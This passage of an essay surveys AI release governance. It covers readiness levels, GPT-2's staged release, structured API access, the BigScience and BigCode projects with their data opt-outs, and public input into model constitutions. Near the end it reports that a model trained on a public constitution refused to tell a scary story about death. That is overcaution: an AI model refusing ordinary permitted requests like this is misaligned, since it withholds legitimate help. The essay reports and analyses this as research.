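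The panel's living document was a partial answer, since it required the team to keep reviewing the wider issues after the gate. An embedded researcher could also follow decisions made between gates. Neither can halt a project, so they work better as additions to a gate than as replacements. Later advice on geoengineering has kept formal limits. Gupta (2025) presents a scientific opinion that recommends a moratorium on large outdoor experiments and would allow small ones only if they meet broad oversight criteria. She also notes that, in practice, decisions about outdoor experiments have gone far beyond physical harm to include social and political concerns.

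### Readiness levels for machine learning

Another response is to add more gates and start them earlier. Engineers at NASA and elsewhere use technology readiness levels, a scale that tracks a technology from basic idea to working system. *The Societal Readiness Thinking Tool* describes each level as a "risk-gate" that a technology passes through, and lists EPSRC and the European Commission among the funders that have adopted the scale.

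In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. They thought developers too often rushed a model from the laboratory into a product. Their version has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, with a review at each. A system made of several parts is placed at the level of its least ready part.

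The first reviews are small and technical. At level 0, the head of the research team checks whether an idea is mathematically sound and potentially useful. At level 1, fellow researchers examine the early experiments, and at level 2 the team must support its earlier claims with reproducible results. Engineers and colleagues from applied AI join the review at level 3.

At level 4, the team has to show that the technology works on real data for at least one practical use. The review covers privacy and security, and Lavin and colleagues expect every organisation to have discussed possible harm or discrimination by this point. The team then decides whether to continue. Lavin and colleagues say projects often pause here. Level 5 should be hard to pass because the organisation is about to commit the resources for a product. The level 6 review includes legal compliance and another look at ethics.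 At level 7, reviewers concentrate on data and testing, but they should also emphasise ethics, because problems may be easier to deal with then than just before launch.

The decision whether and when to deploy comes at level 8, where the team goes through every requirement with a panel representing all the stakeholders. Reviews continue after deployment at level 9, and any change to a component sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. Teams can also return to earlier levels at other times, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. A document called a TRL Card goes with the technology and records its data, intended use, known weaknesses and ethical issues.

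This arrangement gives reviewers many more chances to intervene than the single gate for the SPICE trial did. But it leaves most of the reviewing to the organisation building the system, and the full range of stakeholders appears only at level 8. By then the organisation has spent heavily on the product and has a strong reason to release it. The levels also fit a tool with a specific use better than a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list all the ways people will use it.

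Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven", but their evidence is mostly examples from their own work. In the most detailed one, a method for finding unusual images was developed into two tools, one for inspecting brain tissue and one for detecting faults in metal surfaces. They credit the reviews with identifying early on the need for confidence scores and human experts. Data checks also raised the concern that users might gradually skew the system's input by choosing only certain images. These changes are useful, but there was no similar project without reviews to compare against. At least part of the sample TRL Card for the brain-tissue tool is a joke, since it names "S. Wozniak" as the product owner and "S. Jobs" as the reviewer.

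Examples from 2021 can't show whether other organisations adopted the levels afterwards. OpenAI's later process is similar, with reviews before research models move to internal and then external deployment. This similarity is weak evidence that the levels influenced OpenAI, because carmakers and aerospace companies were already using readiness levels.

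## GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model

In 2019, two years before Lavin and colleagues published their readiness levels, OpenAI tried a less formal kind of review with its language model GPT-2. It published the model in four sizes between February and November and called this a staged release. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) credits the company with coining the term.

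GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. It could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more, but users often needed a few tries to get a good result, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a small version and a technical paper. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

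The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, another name for its weights. OpenAI reached that size in four steps:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Also published at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release so far and a legal agreement for sharing models |
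| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's earlier announcements give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

OpenAI had not announced this sequence in February, when it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the staged release as a change of position in May. OpenAI had also finished training the full model before the first release, so what it learned during 2019 was likely to affect who received GPT-2 and when, but not the model itself.

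### What OpenAI waited to observe

In May, OpenAI said it wanted to give people time after each step to examine the model, discuss its implications and evaluate the effects of releasing it. Before publishing the 355-million-parameter version, it considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size and how much human help this took. It looked for misuse and asked experts what might be happening that it could not observe. It also weighed the demand for beneficial uses, early demonstrations such as a product-review generator, and the chance that someone else would soon publish a similar model.

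The chance that other groups could replicate a model could only count in favour of releasing it. OpenAI believed that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would have protected people very little, however harmful it was.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, which accompanied the third model (774 million parameters) in August, says that a finding by a research partner or malicious use of that model could still change the plan to publish the full one. OpenAI didn't specify what kind of finding or how much misuse would be enough. Schuett and colleagues state the rule more firmly, saying that a developer releases larger models only if it observes no meaningful misuse, but someone still has to decide what counts as meaningful.

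OpenAI's pauses gave outsiders a chance to advise, but they were not stage gates in the strict sense, because OpenAI chose its own questions, judged the answers and decided whether to continue. In the SPICE project, the research councils had given the team five written criteria and kept control of the money for the balloon trial.

### The partners' studies

Four research organisations studied the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

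The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In one group, 72 per cent judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person generated the samples and periodically selected some to show readers. The result therefore measures what a person can do with GPT-2, and the model would probably have scored lower without the selection.

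Researchers at Cornell also compared model sizes. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes their surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, on 24 July 2019, 125 people read each version of a story about North Korea. One version was the original from the New York Times, and GPT-2 wrote the other three from short prompts. The researchers ran the surveys on three dates because they were testing three models, so differences between the groups of readers could explain a little of the difference in results between model sizes.

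According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. The comparison was reasonable because anyone could already download the 774-million model, but it also shows how staging can make each release easier to justify than the one before. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million model, and OpenAI had already accepted 0.65 points of that increase when it released the 774-million model in August.

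Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied deliberate misuse by fine-tuning four sets of GPT-2 models to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The experiment showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. The researchers also found that automatic detectors performed poorly on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

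OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings might stop the release. In November it reported Middlebury's results and published the full model anyway. It may have been right that a demonstration was not enough to stop the release, but without a threshold set in advance, nobody outside the company could tell whether Middlebury's findings had come close to changing the decision.

The Texas researchers studied how well software could recognise GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model on a specialised subject, and whether a detector made for one model would work on another. OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. It detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate.

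The gap matters because people write most text. If 100 of 10,000 articles on a website come from a model, a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind will flag 95 generated articles and 495 human ones, so more than four in five flagged articles will be human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten. OpenAI concluded that platforms would need to combine detectors with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

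Better detection was another reason for OpenAI to publish its larger models. Their text was harder to recognise, but detectors became more accurate and robust when researchers trained them on it. Releasing the detector also helped defenders improve detection, although it let adversaries practise evading it.

The Oregon group developed tests for bias, called bias probes. OpenAI ran its own checks for gender, racial and religious bias, and admitted that they weren't comprehensive. It used the results in GPT-2's model card, a short document that describes a model and its known problems. Because the review began after training, these findings changed only the documentation.

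### Checking and copying the model

Researchers outside the partnerships had much less to work with. OpenAI published roughly 250,000 sample outputs for each model and setting, along with some of the training text, which was enough for research on detection. But these researchers could not fine-tune the full model, as Middlebury had, or repeat the tests behind OpenAI's claims. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the public response, reports that news coverage and Twitter mostly treated the decision as a publicity stunt, though it suggests that both favoured angry reactions. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a commentary on the August release, complains that nobody could replicate the results without the code and training details.

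People tried to replicate the full-sized GPT-2 anyway. An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second GPT-2 model. In a post titled *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would publish a full-sized version on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. This reversed the burden of proof that OpenAI had adopted in February. The date passed, and in August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet made a model of that size public.

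That changed soon afterwards. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling reproduced the full model and put its weights online. The students adapted code from Grover, a similar model by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Like OpenAI, they trained their model on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Google provided the computing, which they estimated was worth about $50,000.

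The students could not find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data or get answers from GPT-2's developers. Their model still predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets they tried, so the copy was also a partial check on OpenAI's claims. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that publishing it was reasonable because so many other people could replicate GPT-2, and because models that generate text were the best tools available for detecting generated text.

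In February, OpenAI had acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results, but said its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give people more time for discussion. The Brown release showed how short that extra time was, though it didn't refute the argument. The public had access to the full capability before OpenAI's last step, and by November other developers had published larger models, so withholding the full model would by then have prevented very little. OpenAI said it finished the sequence to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

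Cheaper computing has since shortened such delays further. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes a later reproduction by Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2024), a software developer's weblog, puts the cost of training a "GPT-2 class" model at around $20, though that could include the smaller versions of GPT-2.

### What the delay achieved

OpenAI's first lesson was that coordination between developers is difficult but possible. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations awkward because they concerned unreleased, proprietary systems, and it often wasn't clear whom to approach. Still, the makers of Grover and the company Hugging Face explicitly adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs, an AI start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and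 pointed out that this was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. These decisions are the best evidence that the delay influenced anyone outside OpenAI.

The evidence about harm is weaker. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. However, anyone could run a downloaded copy in private, so OpenAI couldn't reliably see how people used it, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The absence of known misuse might mean that the caution worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse.

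Small models were also an imperfect guide to the effects of a large one. A spammer who found the 124-million-parameter version too incoherent to use might have found the full version useful. Each stage could show what people did with the model already released, but OpenAI had to decide whether to release the next one.

CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* credits the episode with starting the debate about when AI researchers should hold back their work. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, reflected on it in 2024. According to Willison, Clark warned that governments rarely give up powers, but still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's capabilities and social effects more systematically. Such monitoring would have helped with GPT-2, because OpenAI had to judge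 the effects of its own release with little information.

### Release through a company's servers

OpenAI announced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in 2020. It kept the model's weights private and provided access through an application programming interface (API), first to selected developers and later to paying customers. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers through the API and receives the model's output.

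Schuett and colleagues discuss this as "structured access". The company can check who its customers are and restrict their use if necessary, while still letting people use and study the model. It can start with a few users and admit more as it learns. It can also withdraw access, which wasn't possible once people had downloaded GPT-2.

This also avoids having to predict a large model's effects from a small one, because the first users can have the same model everyone else will get. The company can see what those users ask the model to do. Later developers could also stage a release by capability and safeguard, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

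However, the arrangement leaves outsiders more dependent on the company. They need its permission to examine the weights or fine-tune the model, and therefore to run a study like Middlebury's. Schuett and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Because the company earns money by admitting more users, it has a reason to treat ambiguous evidence as good enough.

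They suggest that an ethics board could help by writing the company's release strategy, commissioning outside reviews and, if it had the power, vetoing or delaying a release. Google DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. But a board without binding power may be able to do little except resign. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

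### The Partnership on AI's guidance

During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members come from companies, universities and civil society. The partnership later produced broader advice for developers, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can serve as the basis for many applications.

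In the version online in July 2026, a developer answers questions about how capable the model is, how people will get access to it, and whether it is a major update to an existing model. The guidance has three levels of capability: specialised models, more advanced or general-purpose ones, and frontier models. It also distinguishes four types of release:

- Open access: anyone can obtain the weights.
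- Restricted API and hosted access: people use the model through a service that the provider controls.
- Closed development: only staff and a limited number of outside testers can use the model.
- Research release: the developer shares a model of limited use to demonstrate an idea.

The website then lists suitable practices, with a suggested minimum and further recommendations. A developer that plans a phased rollout chooses its current stage and returns to the guidance as the plan progresses. The Partnership on AI also encourages developers to repeat their reviews after a major update, such as connecting a model to live databases. The release of GPT-2's four sizes had no equivalent step, but repeated reviews suit models that companies keep changing on their own servers.

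The partnership calls the guidance a living document, but parts of it are out of date. It still lists GPT-4 and Bard, Google's former chatbot, as examples of the middle level of capability. One of its tests for a frontier model is whether the developer lets the model execute commands or act directly in the world. Many commercial AI agents now meet that test, including some that are far from the most capable.

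Even for specialised models, which the guidance classes as the least risky, the suggested minimum includes testing before release and rules about when not to release a model. Social scientists should join the review team if the model's uses could injure people or threaten their rights. Consulting affected users is recommended but isn't part of the minimum. The guidance is voluntary, and developers classify their own models, so its effect depends on how seriously they take it.

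The partnership also reminds developers that they can't shut down systems that others build from published weights. When developers plan to publish a model's weights, most of the review therefore has to happen beforehand.

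## BigScience and BigCode: open projects with ethics and participation built in

BigScience and BigCode were open research collaborations that planned from the start to publish their models' weights. BigScience made BLOOM, a language model for 46 human languages, and BigCode made StarCoder, a model that writes code. In both projects, people working on ethics and law took part while engineers were still choosing the training data.

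The main accounts of both projects come from insiders. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) look back on a project they helped to run, which tried to avoid the common approach of "train first, ask questions later". *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) documents BigCode's decisions, costs and timetable.

| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
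| People | Over 1,200 registered, of whom 365 made contributions the organisers could trace | 675 by May 2023 |
| Structure | 30 working groups | Working groups and smaller task forces |
| Who decided | Participants, by consensus | Working groups, with a steering committee to break ties |
| Who provided the computing | The French state | Hugging Face and ServiceNow, a business software company |
| Timetable | January 2021 to July 2022 | September 2022 to May 2023 |
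| Main model | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | StarCoder, 15.5 billion parameters |

### BigScience's working groups and their deadline

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the organisations that build and run Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They were concerned that companies were training the largest language models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models were most likely to hurt. The project won a grant of computing time to build a model about the size of GPT-3. It had no money to pay contributors, so most of them volunteered.

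Ten proposed working groups grew to 30 as more people joined. Some groups designed and trained the model, while others handled data, evaluation, ethics or law. At a week-long event, 30 legal scholars examined the laws that might apply in different countries. The groups' working documents were public by default, and many technical discussions took place on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Outsiders could therefore see far more of BLOOM's development than they had seen of GPT-2's.

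Before a group made a decision, it was supposed to address the concerns of everyone directly affected or with relevant expertise. The project wrote an ethical charter this way, alternating live meetings with written comments. It then adopted the final version by questionnaire, because many collaborators had no time for ethical debates. The questionnaire reached more people but left less room to argue over individual points.

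Working by consensus was harder with a deadline. The computing grant set the date by which the training data had to be ready. Ideally, the groups would have agreed rules for handling data, then found sources, then cleaned and analysed the text, but they had to do much of this at the same time. When a milestone was at risk, the bottom-up project often relied on Hugging Face to assign its own staff, and two of the company's employees worked as programme managers. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

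### Choosing BLOOM's languages and sources

BigScience wanted as many people as possible to be able to use its model, but it also wanted people who knew each language to choose the text. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe in *BLOOM* how the project tried to do both. The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to work on the data. On the advice of language communities, they expanded from Swahili to the wider Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Zulu, and from Hindi and Urdu to other Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing.

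This rule gave volunteers direct power over what the model would learn. It also made the list depend on who had joined and had time to spare. BLOOM's training languages don't include German, Russian or Japanese, although the project had contributors living in Germany, Russia and Japan.

Volunteers proposed sources at a series of hackathons, some run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The hackathons and smaller efforts for particular languages produced 252 sources. Fluent speakers also adjusted the filters for each language. Le Scao and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong without such care. In one dataset, a block list meant to remove pornography also removed text about LGBTQ people and text in African American English. The Reddit links OpenAI used to select GPT-2's training data led to models that favoured American views.

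But a model of BLOOM's size needed more text than the volunteers had gathered. BigScience added OSCAR, a large collection of web pages, partly to make full use of its grant of computing time, the size of which also influenced the schedule. OSCAR made up 38 per cent of the final data.

The finished dataset was also very uneven. English made up about 30 per cent of it, while the 21 Niger-Congo languages together made up less than 0.03 per cent. BLOOM still translated Swahili into English well, scoring 37.4 on a standard measure on which M2M, a dedicated translation model, scored 30.4. But it scored only about 1 between Swahili and Yoruba in either direction, so including a language did not guarantee its speakers a useful model.

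The data governance group had a more ambitious plan, for an international network in which people with rights over a text could agree with its hosts on how others might use it. BigScience could not fully set this up before training began, but the group's work still changed how it collected and shared data. As a substitute for the network, BigScience asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate for as long as possible so it could treat each one differently. It offered direct access to only 223 of the dataset's 498 parts, because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with providers.

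### Licences that restrict harmful uses

BigScience's charter named both openness and responsibility as values, which can conflict once anyone can download a model. The project tried to reconcile them with a licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) had proposed that developers write limits on use into their licences, so that the limits would have legal force and supplement government rules.

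Anyone may use BLOOM free of charge, subject to 13 restrictions. BigScience based these on its charter and on the model's intended uses and known limitations. The restrictions also cover models derived from BLOOM, for example by fine-tuning. They don't apply to the project's software, which BigScience released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

BigCode adopted the same approach. The licence for SantaCoder, its first and much smaller model, prohibits uses such as generating malware. Anyone who shares StarCoder, or a modified version of it, must pass on the same or similar restrictions and include documentation at least as good as the original. BigCode also lets other developers reuse the text of the licence.

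Many developers have since adopted licences of this kind. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) covers more than 170,000 online model repositories and reports that adoption is growing. It also finds that the many different versions could confuse users, and recommends a common standard with room for special cases such as medicine.

Adoption is much easier to measure than compliance. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) argues that developers lack good ways to track whether users obey the terms, and that the licences' effectiveness needs more research. As OpenAI found with GPT-2, a developer can't reliably see what people do with a downloaded model. A licence may deter a company with a legal department but probably does little to stop a criminal who wants malware.

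These licences have not become a general rule either. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* records that OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. That licence has no clauses against harmful uses.

### BigCode's tool for removing code

BigCode was open in much the same way as BigScience but had firmer leadership. Applicants generally needed a professional background in research and time to commit. Participants could join any working group and take part in its decisions. If a group couldn't agree, its leader arranged a discussion, and the steering committee decided only as a last resort. Hugging Face and ServiceNow contributed the equivalent of about six full-time employees, and the organisers estimate that volunteers gave at least as much time.

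The project's training data came from The Stack, a large collection of code that ServiceNow had gathered from public pages on GitHub. BigCode kept only code with permissive licences, which put few conditions on reuse. But many programmers had chosen those licences before anyone trained language models on code, so a licence was weak evidence that they would agree to this use. BigCode therefore decided to let them withdraw their code.

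On 15 November 2022, BigCode launched a website called "Am I in The Stack?", where programmers could look for their own code. If they found any, they could request its removal in two clicks. BigCode checked that the request came from the GitHub account that owned the code, then left the code out of later versions.

When BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data, it removed the code of 44 people who had opted out. They had less than three months to do so before the cut-off on 9 February 2023, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. The removals were tiny compared with the 6.4-terabyte dataset, but people outside the project had changed what went into a model before training, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-2.

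Most of the programmers had probably never heard of The Stack, so those who didn't opt out hadn't necessarily consented. BigCode asked some programmers for their views in interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023. All of those interviewed liked the tool, and none wanted to opt out. However, most of the 50 came from North America and Europe, and many worked in research or attended events about open data, so they were probably more sympathetic to the project than programmers in general.

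Some of the people who opted out thought BigCode should have asked permission first, or that it was unfair to use their work without paying them. Others worried about legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to their code. Some opted out because their code contained personal information or because they thought it wasn't good enough to train on.

Only the owner of a repository (a project's folder of code on GitHub) could withdraw its code, and the owner isn't always the author. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a post on the NixOS software project's forum, a contributor objects to the use of their work but explains that only someone with authority over the project's account can ask for its removal. Permissive licences also let people copy code into other repositories, where it can remain after the original author opts out.

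A request that came after the cut-off could affect only future models, because BigCode would have had to retrain StarCoder to remove the code reliably.

### Removal requests after StarCoder

BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months but didn't keep to that schedule for long. The version used for StarCoder excluded code whose owners had opted out by February 2023. The next version in the dataset's changelog excludes code whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026. A programmer who opted out in the spring of 2023 therefore had to wait more than three years for a new release of that dataset without their code.

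People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. Its terms require users to switch to the newest usable version. Removals take effect in downloaded copies only if users do this, and Hugging Face can't easily inspect those copies.

A second version of the dataset, used for the StarCoder2 models of 2024, drew more complaints. In *Legal issue(s)*, a programmer writing as arborelia objected that it included code with no licence and did not honour removal requests from the previous year, which arborelia said were most of the requests ever made. According to the website, arborelia's code was gone from version 2.1, but StarCoder2 was trained on version 2.0.1, as Hugging Face confirms on the site. This supports part of the complaint but doesn't show how many requests the project missed.

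BigCode had designed the request process well, with a simple form and a quick check of ownership. The later problems were mostly about maintenance. Somebody has to handle requests, publish new versions and make sure the next model uses them, long after a research project has released its model and its volunteers have moved on.

### Who took part, and who didn't

While its goals were still open, BigScience made a serious effort to recruit beyond its own circle, approaching grassroots organisations, advocacy groups, national libraries and universities in different parts of the world. It also tried to appoint a diverse set of working-group leaders and let people pursue research that would not directly improve BLOOM. Some working groups became separate projects, for example on biomedical or historical texts.

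Even so, most of the 24 participants who answered a survey at the end had a background in computer science and had worked mainly with other computer scientists. Respondents were positive about the project overall but criticised the dominance of English and the communication between groups, and many wanted more steering. The respondents were only about 2 per cent of those registered and may have been the most committed. Unpaid work also favours people whose jobs leave them time for it.

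BigCode's entry requirements made it even more of a researchers' project than BigScience. It paid 1,399 crowd-workers from 35 countries to mark personal information in code so that BigCode could remove it, but they had no say over the model. Neither project consulted a cross-section of the public, though some companies later did so about how their models should behave.

Studies of participation in these projects tend to involve people connected to them. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, interviewed leaders of BigScience and two other communities about how members joined and contributed, and two of the study's authors also wrote the BigScience case study. One author of *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* works at Hugging Face, and another helped write BigCode's governance card. People with these connections know where to look and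 whom to ask, but leaders are also likely to have a better opinion of a project than someone who signed up and then drifted away. Most of those who registered for BigScience left no traceable contribution.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have stopped BLOOM or StarCoder. Neither insider account describes a finding that would have made the project withhold its model, and both projects existed to publish one. The people working on ethics and law could influence the data and the terms of release, but they didn't control a stage gate.

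Both projects also had an easier time than a frontier company would. BigCode wanted to match Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, but neither project needed to sell its model or launch before a rival. BigScience had to compress its work on data because its computing time was fixed, and a competitor six weeks behind would have added to the time pressure. A company would also be reluctant to let competitors read its working documents, but it could copy the removal tool or the rule about fluent speakers without revealing many secrets.

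### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Later open projects have mostly kept BigScience's commitment to publishing but have made less use of early participation. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects, finds that most open models still follow a "develop-then-release" pattern. A small, selected group does the early work, and wider participation begins after publication, when people can adapt the model but can no longer change its training data. Marin, a newer project, instead conducts its research in public from the first day and lets outsiders propose and review changes on GitHub, although this mainly opens early participation to people who can read code.

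Switzerland's Apertus, published in September 2025, is closer to BigScience in its public backing. The decision to build it followed the launch of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with 11,000 specialised chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives the project's reasons, including keeping control of an important technology, respecting data rights, and letting poorer regions reuse parts of the system. *Apertus* (2025) lists models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, training data for Romansh, a Swiss minority language, and a separate study of the "data compliance gap" created by respecting people's opt-outs. Apertus has continued BigScience's and BigCode's work on data rights and shown that a public project can still produce a fairly large model. However, a commitment to data rights doesn't in itself give the people affected a say in release decisions.

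The Stack has continued too, but under different management. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* explains that Hugging Face's code research team made the third version, from 2026, and credited BigCode with groundwork on filtering and governance. Programmers can still check whether the dataset includes their code and ask for its removal, which takes effect in the next update. Companies including Nvidia have trained models on earlier versions, so these requests can also affect models made outside Hugging Face.

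The licence rules have loosened, however. The first version of The Stack left out any repository in which BigCode found no licence. The third version keeps files with no detected licence, even though the public has no right to reuse unlicensed code. Programmers who never gave permission now have to learn that the dataset exists and ask Hugging Face to remove their code.

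## Asking the public how commercial models should behave

Most of the people who shaped BLOOM and StarCoder were researchers or programmers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have instead recruited members of the public and asked them how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI already had written rules for their models, so a suggestion from the public could become a new rule. Developers apply such rules mainly in post-training.

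| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2023 | 2025 | October 2023 and October 2024 |
| Participants | 1,002 | About 1,000 | 1,545, then 887 |
| Location | United States | 19 countries | Four countries, then five |
| Task | Propose rules and vote on them | Rank sample answers and explain why | Discuss policy questions, with a survey before and after |
| Use of the results | Training an experimental model | Internal review of the written rules | Advice to product and policy teams |

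### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which the company writes a list of principles called a constitution. A model compares pairs of responses and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses those choices in reinforcement learning. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowd-workers. Written principles also let people with no technical training propose rules.

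Anthropic tested this with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. They matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

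Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They treated a statement as irrelevant if a constitution couldn't put it into effect. One example was a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

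If the organisers had simply chosen the most popular statements, a large group could have outvoted a small one. Polis therefore sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The organisers ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores only 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants support it. A statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores 0.81. The organisers set the cut-off at 0.723 to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95. After they merged similar statements, the public constitution had 75 principles.

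This method favours statements that hardly anyone opposes. Under the public's principles, the model should be truthful, respectful, friendly and "as smart as possible". The constitution excludes, for example, a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the groups. Huang and colleagues think the low polarisation suggests that public participation could overcome partisan divides, but they acknowledge that people often agree on fairness until they have to apply it. They left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

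Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard one, using the same data and settings. The two models were about equally capable. The public model answered 72.3 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the standard model answered 72.4 per cent. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent respectively. Human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters also compared how harmful the models were, and the difference was barely significant, equivalent to one model winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better.

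The bias results were more encouraging. The test uses questions that don't give enough information to answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine categories, including disability.

Other effects were less predictable. The public model's answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions less well than the standard model's, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give a political opinion more often. The public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one principle favoured the "least scary" response. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing examples of how a model would apply them, so nobody had considered whether this principle should apply to requests for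 horror stories.

### From a suggestion to a training rule

Three of the public's statements were about disability. One was that AI should be adaptable, accessible and flexible, another was only that it should be accessible, and the third was that it should be understanding of people with disabilities. None of the organisers' 21 examples mentioned disability, so participants raised the subject themselves.

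Three people independently decided which statements to merge, then settled their differences by consensus. They combined these three statements into one and reworded it as an instruction, Principle 14, to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". During training, the model used this as one of the standards for choosing between two responses.

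The fall in bias was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain it. That is plausible, but they trained the model on all 75 principles together, so they couldn't isolate the effect of any one. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution.

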